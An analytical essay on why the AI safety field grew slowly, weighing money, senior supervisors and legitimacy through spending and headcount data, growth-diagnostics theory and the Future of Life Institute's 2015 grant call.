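# Whether money, senior researchers or legitimacy held back the growth of AI safety

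## How the AI safety field grew, 2000 to 2026

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Part of it is technical, such as finding ways to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The rest concerns regulation, strategy and advocacy. In 2014 two small institutes did almost all of this work, and by 2025 more than a thousand people worked in the field. People disagree about why it did not grow sooner. The proposed explanations are that the field lacked money, that it had too few researchers experienced enough to train newcomers, and that scientists and donors did not yet take the subject seriously.

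### The organisations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the older of the two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, its declared purpose was at first to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and only later to reduce the risk from an unfriendly one. The other institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and studied humanity's long-run prospects, with AI as one risk among several. Both had close ties in those years to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were the main early donors to the small circle around the two institutes.

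The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, followed in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and then ran an open call for research proposals. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made AI safety a focus area. It became the field's largest donor, and in November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Also in 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, with a founding grant from Open Philanthropy. CHAI brought AI safety into a leading university computer science department.

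Much larger sums soon followed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, and $3.75 million to MIRI. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington. In 2021 former OpenAI staff founded the AI company Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, and Redwood Research, another new organisation, expanded. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX brought a large new fund into the field in 2022, but the fund ended when the exchange collapsed that November.

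OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after FTX collapsed. Governments then entered the field. Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In 2024, one of the field's two original institutes, FHI, closed, and the other, MIRI, gave up most of its technical work for public advocacy.

### The size of the field

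The best figures for the early years are the spending totals Sebastian Farquhar compiled in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts. He added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that such a machine would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. MIRI and FHI together spent $1.75 million in 2014. The total roughly doubled in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and researchers in industry began to take part, and doubled again in 2016. By then more than 50 organisations had a programme of some kind. Most of these programmes must have been tiny, since the average comes to about $130,000 and MIRI alone accounted for over a quarter of the total.

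*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the fullest source on the number of people in the field. Stephen McAleese searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents each one devoted to AI safety (two half-time researchers make one full-time equivalent). He estimated a total of about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in his estimate for 2022.

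Research output has grown even faster. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They counted a paper as safety research if it dealt mainly with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The table below shows their counts alongside the figures for money and people.

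| Year | Spending | Full-time equivalents | Safety papers at ten conferences (share of all papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | | |
| 2015 | $3.28m | | |
| 2016 | $6.56m | | |
| 2017 | $10.5m (forecast) | | |
| 2020 | | | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2022 | | about 400 | |
| 2023 | | | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | | | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | | about 1,100 | 1,282 (6.4%) |

The table's columns cover mostly different years, so they don't give a single growth rate. Spending doubled each year from 2014 to 2016. Headcount grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, but some of that rise probably reflects a more thorough search, because McAleese drew up a new list of organisations for the second estimate. The number of papers rose 38-fold in five years.

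### Spending

Spending figures alone cannot show whether money limited the field's growth. If good researchers were available in 2014 and lacked only salaries, spending would have risen as soon as donors arrived. If donors were instead waiting for people worth paying, spending would have risen as suitable people turned up. The doubling of 2015 and 2016 fits either explanation. Data on unspent money would help distinguish them, but Farquhar's totals leave out donors' idle reserves because he tried to count money when the work took place, not when a donor announced a grant or set funds aside.

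The timing of the growth also depends partly on an assumption. Universities take months to release grant money, so Farquhar assumed that the researchers who won FLI grants in 2015 spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A different schedule would move some of the growth from one year to another.

The spending figures also overstate how much research grew, because industry researchers cost more. Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI during 2016. Farquhar put the cost of an industry researcher at very roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, or about ten times the cost of a lightly funded non-profit researcher. Each move from such a non-profit job would add about $270,000 a year to the field's spending without adding any staff. Twelve of these moves, each counted for a full year,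 would account for the whole increase in spending between 2015 and 2016. The real effect was smaller, because DeepMind had only three or four full-time equivalents on safety at the end of 2016, and most of them had only just arrived.

For later years, large grants are a poor guide to annual spending on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was nearly three times what Farquhar expected the entire field to spend in 2017, but OpenAI spread the money over several years and worked mostly on building AI systems rather than making them safe. Anyone estimating safety spending has to judge how much of such a grant to count.

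### People

Headcount is a more direct measure of the field's growth, but it is hard to decide whom to count. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, which left out many researchers doing safety work in university departments and institutes that do not use the label. The academic expected these omissions to outweigh any overcounting, and McAleese agreed that his figure was a proxy. A staff member at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed to an error in the other direction. McAleese had listed 25 people at the centre, but the staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the risks from highly advanced AI. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

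Safety staff at the AI companies are especially hard to count from outside. McAleese's tables give a combined total of about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Neither figure comes from the companies' own records.

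The headcount data for the early years are close to useless. McAleese's tables give each organisation's founding year and a single staff figure, with nothing for the years in between. The technical groups on his list that existed by 2016 have 108 staff in total, but that includes 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Farquhar's information at the time was that DeepMind had three or four and OpenAI had about one. MIRI, then the largest research group in the field, had seven research fellows. The true number of technical researchers in 2016 was therefore well below 108, and growth since then has been faster than the 21% a year that McAleese got by fitting a curve to his data.

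A headcount also gives beginners and experienced researchers the same weight, so it is little help in judging whether the field was short of experienced people. McAleese's table counts five people for a student team at Harvard and four for the Alignment Research Center, which the well-known researcher Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

### Output

Papers are easier to count than people, but the count depends even more on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, explains in *How we define AI safety* that there is no widely accepted standard for what belongs in AI safety research, so its staff had to write their own, very broad definition. Using it, ETO counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 in *Still a drop in the bucket*, or about 2% of all AI research. Silva and Oduro, who used a narrower definition and searched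 only ten conferences, found 320 papers from 2020 to 2023. The two counts differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so quoting either one alone could mislead. Much of the gap comes from the number of journals and conferences searched, and the years also differ.

Silva and Oduro took the narrow definition from the AI companies' safety frameworks in order to criticise it. They argue that the frameworks leave out harm to Black people and other groups that AI systems already affect, and they count research on discrimination and privacy separately, as AI ethics. Whether or not their criticism is right, the scope of "safety" is a choice, as they point out. Including AI ethics would make the field larger in 2020 and its rise afterwards much less steep, because ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout.

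Conferences have also expanded. The ten in the study accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so the number of safety papers rose 38-fold but their share of all papers rose 13-fold, which is still very fast. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers, however, fall under interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. These subjects are also useful to anyone who wants a commercial product to behave well. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with deception by AI systems, methods for controlling untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. A count of papers cannot show how many researchers aimed to prevent a catastrophe, or how many would have done the same research under another name.

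Earlier surveys place the start of the rise in the mid-2010s. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth in yearly publications from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The first large grants arrived in the same two years that AI became visibly more powerful, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the grants from that of AI progress. Publications would probably have risen to some extent without the grants.

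### The question in terms of years

Headcount is the best of the three measures of the field's size, although it doesn't show how experienced people are. Almost any input would have helped the field grow a little, so it is more useful to estimate how much sooner the field would have reached a given size with more of that input. If the field reached about 1,100 people in 2025 and would have reached that number in 2021 with more of some input, the extra input would have saved four years.

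If the field grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, an early boost that multiplies its size by *k* without changing *g* lets it reach each later size ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) years sooner. At McAleese's 21% a year, doubling the field before 2015 would have brought its later growth forward by 3.6 years. The gain would have been about two years at the 40% annual growth of 2022 to 2025, and exactly one year at the rate spending grew in 2015 and 2016.

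The calculation assumes that the field's growth depends on its earlier size, as when researchers train students who train others. There is some reason to doubt this. Groups founded in 2020 or later employ roughly four-fifths of the technical staff on McAleese's list. The British, American and European government bodies, all founded in 2023 and 2024, employ about an eighth of the whole field, and it is hard to see how a larger MIRI in 2012 would have persuaded governments to set them up before ChatGPT existed. To the extent that outside events such as ChatGPT's release drove the growth, an early boost would have made the field larger in 2015 but not much larger in 2025. But many of the new groups needed founders and staff who already knew the subject, and those people came from the smaller field of the 2010s.

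The question is therefore which input, if increased before 2015, would have made the field reach its later size sooner, and by how many years.

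## What it means for one input to hold back growth

A young field is usually short of money, experienced staff and reputation at the same time, and more of any of them would do some good. A list of everything the AI safety field lacked in 2014 would therefore not explain why it was small. Development economists face a similar problem. A poor country may have bad schools, bad roads, expensive credit and weak courts, and its government lacks the staff and political support to fix them all at once. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that such a government start with the most binding constraint, the obstacle whose easing would do most for growth. Many countries had adopted similar market reforms over the previous 15 years, with very different results, and the economists thought the reforms had often missed whatever was holding a country back.

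The binding constraint on the growth of AI safety is the input that would have raised growth most if it alone had increased. The candidates are money, supervisors and legitimacy. A supervisor is a researcher experienced enough to choose good problems and train others. Legitimacy is how far researchers, universities and donors accept the field as serious work.

### Shadow prices

An input's shadow price is the gain from one more unit of it. Tovey (2020), in *Linear Optimization and Duality*, describes it as what one would be willing to pay for that unit. If *Z* is the highest value of the goal that the available inputs allow and *b* is the supply of one input, that input's shadow price is ∂*Z*/∂*b*, the change in *Z* for each unit of change in *b*. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, derive the rule that a partly idle input has a shadow price of zero, because more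 of it would only add to the idle stock. They also point out that a shadow price holds only over a certain range. Beyond that range, some other input usually runs short.

Hausmann and colleagues use the same kind of quantity for obstacles. They write *λ* for the gain in welfare from slightly reducing one obstacle, such as a tax on investment, leaving aside any effect on the others. The most binding constraint is the obstacle with the largest *λ*, which need not be the biggest obstacle. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its firms have no projects worth borrowing for.

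### An illustrative example

Let *N* be the number of researchers who have both a salary and a supervisor. Let *M* be the money available each year, *c* the yearly cost of one researcher, *S* the number of supervisors, *s* the number of researchers each supervisor can take, and *W* the number of people willing to do the work. Then

*N* = min(*M*/*c*, *s* × *S*, *W*)

where "min" means the smallest of the three quantities. Legitimacy enters most directly through *W*, since people join a respectable field more readily.

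In this example, *M* is $1.75 million, the amount MIRI and FHI together spent in 2014, and the other figures are hypothetical. A researcher costs $150,000 a year, six supervisors can take three researchers each, and 40 people are willing to join. The formula omits the supervisors' pay. There is then enough money for about 12 researchers and enough supervision for 18, so the field has about 12.

Money holds back growth in this case. Each further $150,000 pays for one more researcher, while a seventh supervisor would have nobody to supervise. This is true only for the next $950,000, because all 18 places are full once the budget reaches $2.7 million. After that, more money alone adds no researchers, but each further supervisor adds three if the budget has another $450,000 to pay them.

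| Yearly money | Researchers money allows | Researchers supervision allows | Supervised researchers | Gain from another $150,000 | Gain from a seventh supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75m | 11.7 | 18 | 11.7 | 1 | 0 |
| $2.70m | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| $4.00m | 26.7 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 3 |

At exactly $2.7 million, adding only money or only supervisors would not help, but the field would lose one researcher if it lost $150,000 and three if it lost a supervisor. McCarl and Spreen give a similar example of a producer who can make at most 50 of each of two products and at most 100 altogether. Raising the overall limit to 101 adds no profit, because the producer is already making 50 of each, but lowering it to 99 reduces profit by two units. The limit's shadow price is therefore zero for an increase and two for a decrease. Likewise, if the AI safety field shrank after a donor such as FTX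 withdrew, it would not follow that a larger donation would have made it grow.

The example also shows that an input can bind at the margin without being what keeps a field small. With a budget of $1.75 million, money is by definition the binding constraint, but an unlimited budget would raise the number of researchers only from about 12 to 18. Employing all 40 willing recruits would take $6 million and 14 supervisors. The increase to 18 is 54% (from an unrounded 11.7). If the field kept that whole advantage and then grew by 21% a year, it would reach each later size about 2.3 years sooner, or 1.3 years sooner if it grew by 40% a year. In this example, no early donation could save more time unless it also produced supervisors.

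### Inputs that can replace one another

The formula treats money, supervisors and recruits as needed in fixed proportions, so a surplus of one never makes up for a shortage of another. Many statistical studies of why some countries grow faster than others make the opposite assumption, that a country can compensate for a low value of one variable with a high value of another (Lippolis 2022, *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*).

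The choice between these assumptions changes the answer a great deal. Suppose the number of researchers is the geometric mean of the two limits, √(*M*/*c* × *s* × *S*), instead of the smaller one, and there is no limit on recruits. With the same figures, the field has about 14.5 researchers. Doubling the money raises that to 20.5, and doubling it again raises it to 29, whereas under the original formula the number stops at 18. With the geometric mean, more money always adds researchers, though each extra dollar adds fewer than the one before.

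There is also no obvious bottleneck in the second version. A 10% increase in money and a 10% increase in supervisors each add about 5% to the number of researchers. The effects look unequal when single units are compared, since another $150,000 adds about 0.6 of a researcher and another supervisor adds about 1.2. But a supervisor is the better purchase only if finding and employing one costs less than about $290,000. Calling one input alone "the bottleneck" therefore assumes that the others could not easily replace it.

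AI safety probably falls somewhere between the two versions, depending on the period. Over a year or two, fixed proportions seem to describe the field better, because nobody can turn a new graduate into an experienced research leader that quickly. Over a longer period, there is more room to adjust. Assistants and written courses might let each supervisor take four people instead of three, which would raise the limit in the example from 18 to 24.

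### Scarce, expensive and early inputs

An input can be scarce without holding back growth. Brazil and El Salvador both grew slowly in the 1990s and had low savings and poorly schooled workforces, but Hausmann and colleagues found that they paid very different prices for savings and education. In 1998 Brazil's real overnight interest rate was over 30% and its foreign debt had reached 460% of its exports, so the country was straining to get any savings it could. El Salvador paid some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks had enough spare money to lend to firms in neighbouring countries. Brazil's wage premium for educated workers was about the highest in Latin America, while El Salvador's was below average. More savings or more graduates would probably have helped Brazil, but El Salvador was not making full use of those it had.

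An input can have a high market price without holding back growth. The market price is what a buyer pays for another unit, and the shadow price is what that unit would be worth to the buyer. Industry researchers were already expensive in 2016, but a small institute could have no use for another senior researcher because it had no money left to hire people for that researcher to supervise. Conversely, a shortage of volunteers may hold back a field even though they cost nothing.

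Whether an input held back growth depends on the effect of having more of it than the field actually had. Money coming first is therefore weak evidence that it held back growth. Without donors such as Thiel and Tallinn, the early institutes could have paid nobody, so some money was necessary. But some supervisors and willing recruits were necessary too, since the formula gives zero if any of its terms is zero.

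### Four tests

Shadow prices are rarely public, so they usually have to be inferred. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) is a guide to inferring them and contains four tests. As Lippolis lists them, a constraint is likely to bind if its shadow price is high, if changes in it significantly change the goal, if people are trying to bypass it, and if those who depend on it less are more likely to thrive. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies the tests to skilled workers, which makes it the closest model for a shortage of supervisors.

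An input that holds back growth has a high shadow price, meaning that a little more of it would add a lot of growth. If money was the constraint, donors would have been turning away proposals nearly as good as the ones they funded, from people ready to start. If senior researchers were, organisations would have left senior posts open for months and offered large premiums to fill them. Legitimacy isn't bought and sold, but its value can be inferred from the extra pay a mainstream researcher would need to work openly on the subject, or the career prospects they would have to sacrifice.

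High pay for a skill is useful evidence mainly when considered alongside what happens to people without that skill. Santos and Hani suggest that high returns to a degree, combined with high unemployment among people without one, are a sign that skills are in demand and that something stops people from acquiring them. The equivalent in AI safety would be strong competition for senior researchers while capable beginners could not find positions. Low skill levels alone are weak evidence that a lack of skills is holding back growth. Workers in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the national average in 2010, but they also earned 35.8% less than similar workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling. Poorer teaching did not account for the gap, so it is doubtful that more schooling alone would have made Chiapas much richer.

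Prices can also be misleading. Santos and Hani give the example of a government that caps interest rates, which makes credit look cheap even though some firms cannot get any. Non-profit salaries may work in a similar way. An institute may badly need senior people but still offer low salaries, because its staff accept low pay out of conviction or its donors dislike high salaries.

**Growth moves with the input.** Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, writes that a windfall from abroad sets off an investment boom if the economy lacks capital, but is spent on consumption if the economy lacks good investments. According to Hausmann and colleagues, the latter happened in El Salvador, where money sent home by emigrants rose sharply, domestic saving fell by almost as much, and investment hardly changed.

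If money was holding back growth, a new donor should lead within a year or so to more people doing work they would not otherwise have done. If it was not, the money should go into reserves, higher salaries or relabelling, which means describing research one would have done anyway as safety research to get a grant. If supervision was short, adding one good supervisor should lead to several trained juniors. If legitimacy was short, a public endorsement by eminent scientists should bring in applicants and donors even though salaries had not changed.

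**People try to get round the shortage.** If money were short, researchers would work part-time or as volunteers, move to cheap cities, or pay for safety work out of grants for something else. If supervisors were short, beginners would teach one another in study groups, and organisations would recruit experienced people from neighbouring subjects. If legitimacy were lacking, researchers would present safety work as research on reliability, or publish it online instead of sending it to journals. Researchers who present safety work as something else are worried about their reputation, whereas those who relabel other work as safety research are probably after the money.

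**Those who need the scarce input least do best.** Santos and Hani call this the test of camels and hippos, because camels need less water and so do better in a desert. If the field is short of money, theoretical work should outgrow experiments that need a lot of computing. If it is short of supervisors, lone researchers and teams of established ones should outgrow programmes for beginners. If it is short of legitimacy, independent institutes should do better than university departments.

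In the last test, one symptom can easily fit several causes. MIRI, one of the field's two institutes in 2014, was independent and worked mainly on mathematical theory. A shortage of money would favour an organisation like that because theory is cheap, but so would a shortage of legitimacy, because MIRI did not need a university's approval.

Lippolis notes that the guide treats this as a problem in probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a constraint binds, given a symptom, is

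P(binds | symptom) = P(symptom | binds) × P(binds) / P(symptom)

A symptom favours one explanation over another if it is more likely under the first, and the larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. If a shortage of money and a shortage of legitimacy start out equally likely, and a symptom is three times as likely if money was short as if legitimacy was, the odds become three to one in favour of money. MIRI's prominence hardly changes the odds, because either shortage would make it likely. Large unspent funds would change them considerably, since donors seldom leave money unspent while good applicants are waiting. But the donors might have lacked good applicants or doubted that the subject was respectable, so unspent funds would be evidence against a shortage of money without showing which other input was missing.

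### Objections to the tests

The binding constraint changes over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that, as the country grew, the shadow price of its weak institutions rose until they may have become the binding constraint. In the example of the 18 supervised places, the constraint switches at $2.7 million. The tests still work if the evidence and the question concern the same year. A shortage of supervisors in 2022 does not prove that there was one in 2014, when the field was far smaller. Finding the constraint of 2014 would not be enough to say how many years an early donation would have saved, because that also depends on which shortage came next and how soon.

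Several inputs can hold back growth at once. According to Lippolis, Rodriguez asked why a government should remove one constraint entirely when it could halve two. In *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, the economist Avinash Dixit gave up the step-by-step search for a single cause because policymakers must deal with many factors at once. In the example, at $2.7 million, one more supervisor and another $450,000 together add three researchers, but neither adds anyone alone. There is no correct way to divide the credit for those three researchers between the supervisor and the money, so the question of which input was holding the field back has no single answer at that point.

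A related criticism, which Lippolis attributes to Aghion and Durlauf, is harder to answer. The method fails when an input lacks both supply and demand. A field might have few senior researchers because there are no senior posts, and no senior posts because there is nobody to fill them. There would be neither vacancies nor a pay premium, so the first test would miss the shortage. AI safety may have been in roughly this position in 2014, so a lack of advertised senior jobs that year is poor evidence that the field had enough supervisors.

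Mercer-Blackman complained in *Constraints to growth* that development banks using the method seldom arrive at priorities, because almost any problem can be a major constraint in some context. That is a fair warning about how people use the tests, and anyone who favours one explanation for the slow growth of AI safety could find a symptom to support it. The tests are better at ruling explanations out. In El Salvador, for example, Hausmann and colleagues could dismiss high taxation fairly quickly because the top rate of income tax was only 25%. Rodrik himself accepts that the evidence will rarely settle such questions, and claims only that it can often cut a long list of possible constraints to a short one.

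The most serious difficulty for the AI safety question is that the inputs affect each other. Money can pay for training, and a respected scientist who joins the field may attract donors. In the notation of the example, the full effect of more money on the number of researchers is

d*N*/d*M* = ∂*N*/∂*M* + (∂*N*/∂*S*)(d*S*/d*M*) + (∂*N*/∂*W*)(d*W*/d*M*)

The first term is the shadow price of money, and the other two are money's indirect effects through the number of supervisors and willing recruits. With a budget of $4 million, the first term is zero. But if a further $1 million eventually produced one more supervisor, it would add three researchers, at about $333,000 each instead of $150,000. Indirect effects can also be harmful, because money that arrived before there were people to spend it well might pay for weak research and put serious scientists off.

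Hausmann and colleagues include such interactions in their own equation, but they advise governments to concentrate on the largest direct effect because the interactions are so hard to work out in advance. This is sensible advice for a finance minister choosing next year's reforms, but it suits a historical question less well. If a donor had given several million dollars to AI safety in 2005, the indirect effects would have had ten years to build up and could easily have outweighed the direct one. Money could therefore have had a low shadow price in one year and still have had a large effect over a decade, if it could be turned into supervisors or legitimacy at a tolerable cost.

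The second of the four tests is the best protected against this problem, provided that one input changes suddenly and the researcher looks at the results before the other inputs respond. FLI's 2015 open call comes close to such a change because it offered a large sum to a very small field. But it came soon after the Puerto Rico conference, so the field's legitimacy may have been changing too.

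## Money: what open calls for proposals showed

The simplest explanation for the small size of AI safety in 2014 is that hardly anyone would fund it. Early in 2015 FLI held an open call for proposals, and about 300 teams asked for a total of about $100 million, 57 times what MIRI and FHI together had spent the year before. Open Philanthropy read the applications, decided that good ones would otherwise go unfunded, and added money. If this explanation is right, the researchers were already available and the field lacked only a donor.

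Parts of this case are sound. But Open Philanthropy's written assessments of the applications in 2015 and of the results in 2017 suggest that there was a shortage of money, though a fairly small one.

### The 2015 call

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015, just after the Puerto Rico conference, and FLI set aside about $6 million of it for a first round of grants. At the end of March, FLI co-founder Max Tegmark reported the 300 applications in *AI grant results* (2015) and said that FLI had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. In July, Tegmark announced 37 winning teams in *And the winners are…* (2015), which were to share about $7 million over three years. FLI therefore funded about 12% of the applicants and granted about 7% of the money requested.

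A shortage of money would force donors to reject proposals nearly as good as the ones they fund. Open Philanthropy described this situation in its 2015 account of the call. Its staff reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a founder of Anthropic, and concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to prevent this.

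Open Philanthropy set the size of that grant to cover every proposal that the review panel had placed among the strongest. About $93 million of requests remained unfunded, and Open Philanthropy could presumably have met more of them, since it gave $30 million to OpenAI two years later. After seeing the applications, it put the funding shortage at about a fifth of FLI's budget. It may have been cautious because it had named AI risk as a priority cause only that March. Still, the outcome resembles the example of the 18 supervised places, where more money soon stops adding researchers.

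Part of the shortage was also a matter of timing, because the terms of Musk's gift required FLI to pay out $2 million in each of three years. FLI could not spend the whole sum if it funded any project lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

Amodei's part in the first round suggests the opposite. He argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy believed would otherwise have failed at that stage. Ten went through, and four of those (40%) eventually won grants, compared with about half of all the applicants whom FLI invited to submit full proposals. So in the panel's later judgement, the best of the near-misses were almost as good as the proposals that got through without his help. But Amodei had picked them as the best and sat on the panel himself, so the 40% is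 weak evidence about the remaining 200 or more rejected applications.

### Why $100 million overstates the demand

Applying for money takes little effort, and a request shows only what the applicant would accept. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy they were unsure which kinds of research qualified, and a researcher who is unsure has good reason to apply anyway. Others may have asked several funders to pay for the same work. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere.

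The total also covers several years. If most applicants asked for three years of support, they wanted about $33 million a year. The average request was about $333,000, so if the strongest quarter asked for typical amounts, their requests came to about $25 million. The proposals the panel rated most highly cost about $7 million in the end.

The first estimates of proposal quality were too high. Before the second round, FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had received. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and thought they were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the poll had implied. Open Philanthropy noted that FLI was hoping for a grant and so had a reason to present the proposals favorably.

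However, $7 million may be too low a figure. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000, less than a third of the average first-round request, had a better chance. It also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its own costs, at 15%. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing, and some strong teams from leading institutions did withdraw between rounds. Open Philanthropy never learned their reasons but suspected that the small budgets had contributed. Researchers with good alternatives may have needed larger grants, and a call with the same number of awards and three times the money might have attracted better people.

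We also can't know how many of the 300 teams applied because of the money. The call came after the conference, an open letter on research priorities and Musk's publicity had brought AI safety favourable attention. A professor who would have ignored the same offer in 2013 might have applied in 2015 because respected colleagues had signed the letter. Open Philanthropy believed that the call itself also made safety research look more legitimate. Nobody had offered the same $6 million before the attention arrived, so we can't separate the effect of the money from that of the attention. The same sum would probably have attracted at most 300 teams a few years earlier.

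### What the grants bought

If a lack of money was holding the field back, the grants should have produced work that would not otherwise have happened. Open Philanthropy looked into this after a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) left most of the projects unnamed but sorted many of them into groups.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
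|---|---|---|
| Best for field growth | 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have funded them itself; unlikely to have happened without the call |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway; unlikely to have funded them itself |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
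| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Valuable; it later funded both directly |

Many early AI safety researchers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most useful ways of doing good. If none of the groups overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects, and the other eight have no verdict. By this count, about a third of the 37 looked clearly worthwhile, and over a third might have gone ahead in some form without the call for proposals.

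Daniel Dewey, who made most of these judgements, told readers that he had low confidence in them because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He had helped FLI run the call, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. If these connections had any effect, they probably made the review more favourable.

The projects near the funding line are the best evidence on the value of a little more money. About eight of the 37 were below the line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six appeared to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Each project that went well therefore cost about $200,000, which seems like good value. But the review gives no success rate for the other 29 projects, so we can't compare the two groups. FLI might also have funded some of the eight without Open Philanthropy's contribution, by trimming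 other grants. Even so, this record suggests that the field could have used more money in 2015.

The reviewers were surprised at how cheap many of the projects were. A number of them ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. That much money is useful to a professor, for example to pay part of a student's salary, but it is unlikely to get a laboratory to take up a new subject.

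The review also reported that Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried about relabelling. It made no accusations, and outsiders would find the practice hard to detect. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* includes a summary of a project on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a few examples of what the user wants. The researchers planned to make such systems infer what people mean instead of taking their examples literally. This goal is close to a central problem in AI safety, but it is also an ordinary research topic in programming languages. The summary alone doesn't show whether the grant changed what the researchers did.

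Relabelling makes money look more effective than it is. A relabelled project adds an applicant, a grant and some papers to the field's statistics without adding any new effort. FLI reported that the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, but neither figure shows how much of this work was new. Grants for relabelled projects may still do some good, because having to explain how a project bears on safety makes a researcher think about the question. Open Philanthropy counted such exposure among the benefits of the call.

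The other two tests fit a shortage of money but don't prove one. People do seem to have worked around a lack of funds. FLI's own staff were all volunteers, and the effective altruist groups would probably have continued on whatever they could raise, which also means that grants to them made less difference. Cheap work did well, as you would expect when money is scarce. The winners included MIRI's mathematical toy models, case studies of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, and a series of workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was underrepresented among the projects. However, FLI's advice to bid low could also explain this pattern, as could a lack of interest among deep learning researchers.

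### The price of a change of subject

Research on other sciences helps explain why small grants might mostly reach people who were already close to the topic. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied what happens when the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, invites proposals on a chosen subject, as FLI's call did. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply related to the money on offer and to the similarity between the subject and their earlier work.

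More money attracted more applicants, but similarity mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers estimated the cost of this in an earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. At that price, Musk's $10 million would have paid for three scientists to make this small a change for three years.

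The figure doesn't transfer directly to AI, because medical laboratories are expensive and a computer scientist or philosopher may need only a salary and some computing. But even if the price in AI were a tenth as high, a typical FLI grant would have fallen well short of it. An offer of $60,000 a year is likely to attract people whose work is already close to the subject, along with some who can describe their work as close. The 2017 review found many applicants in the first group and raised concerns about the second.

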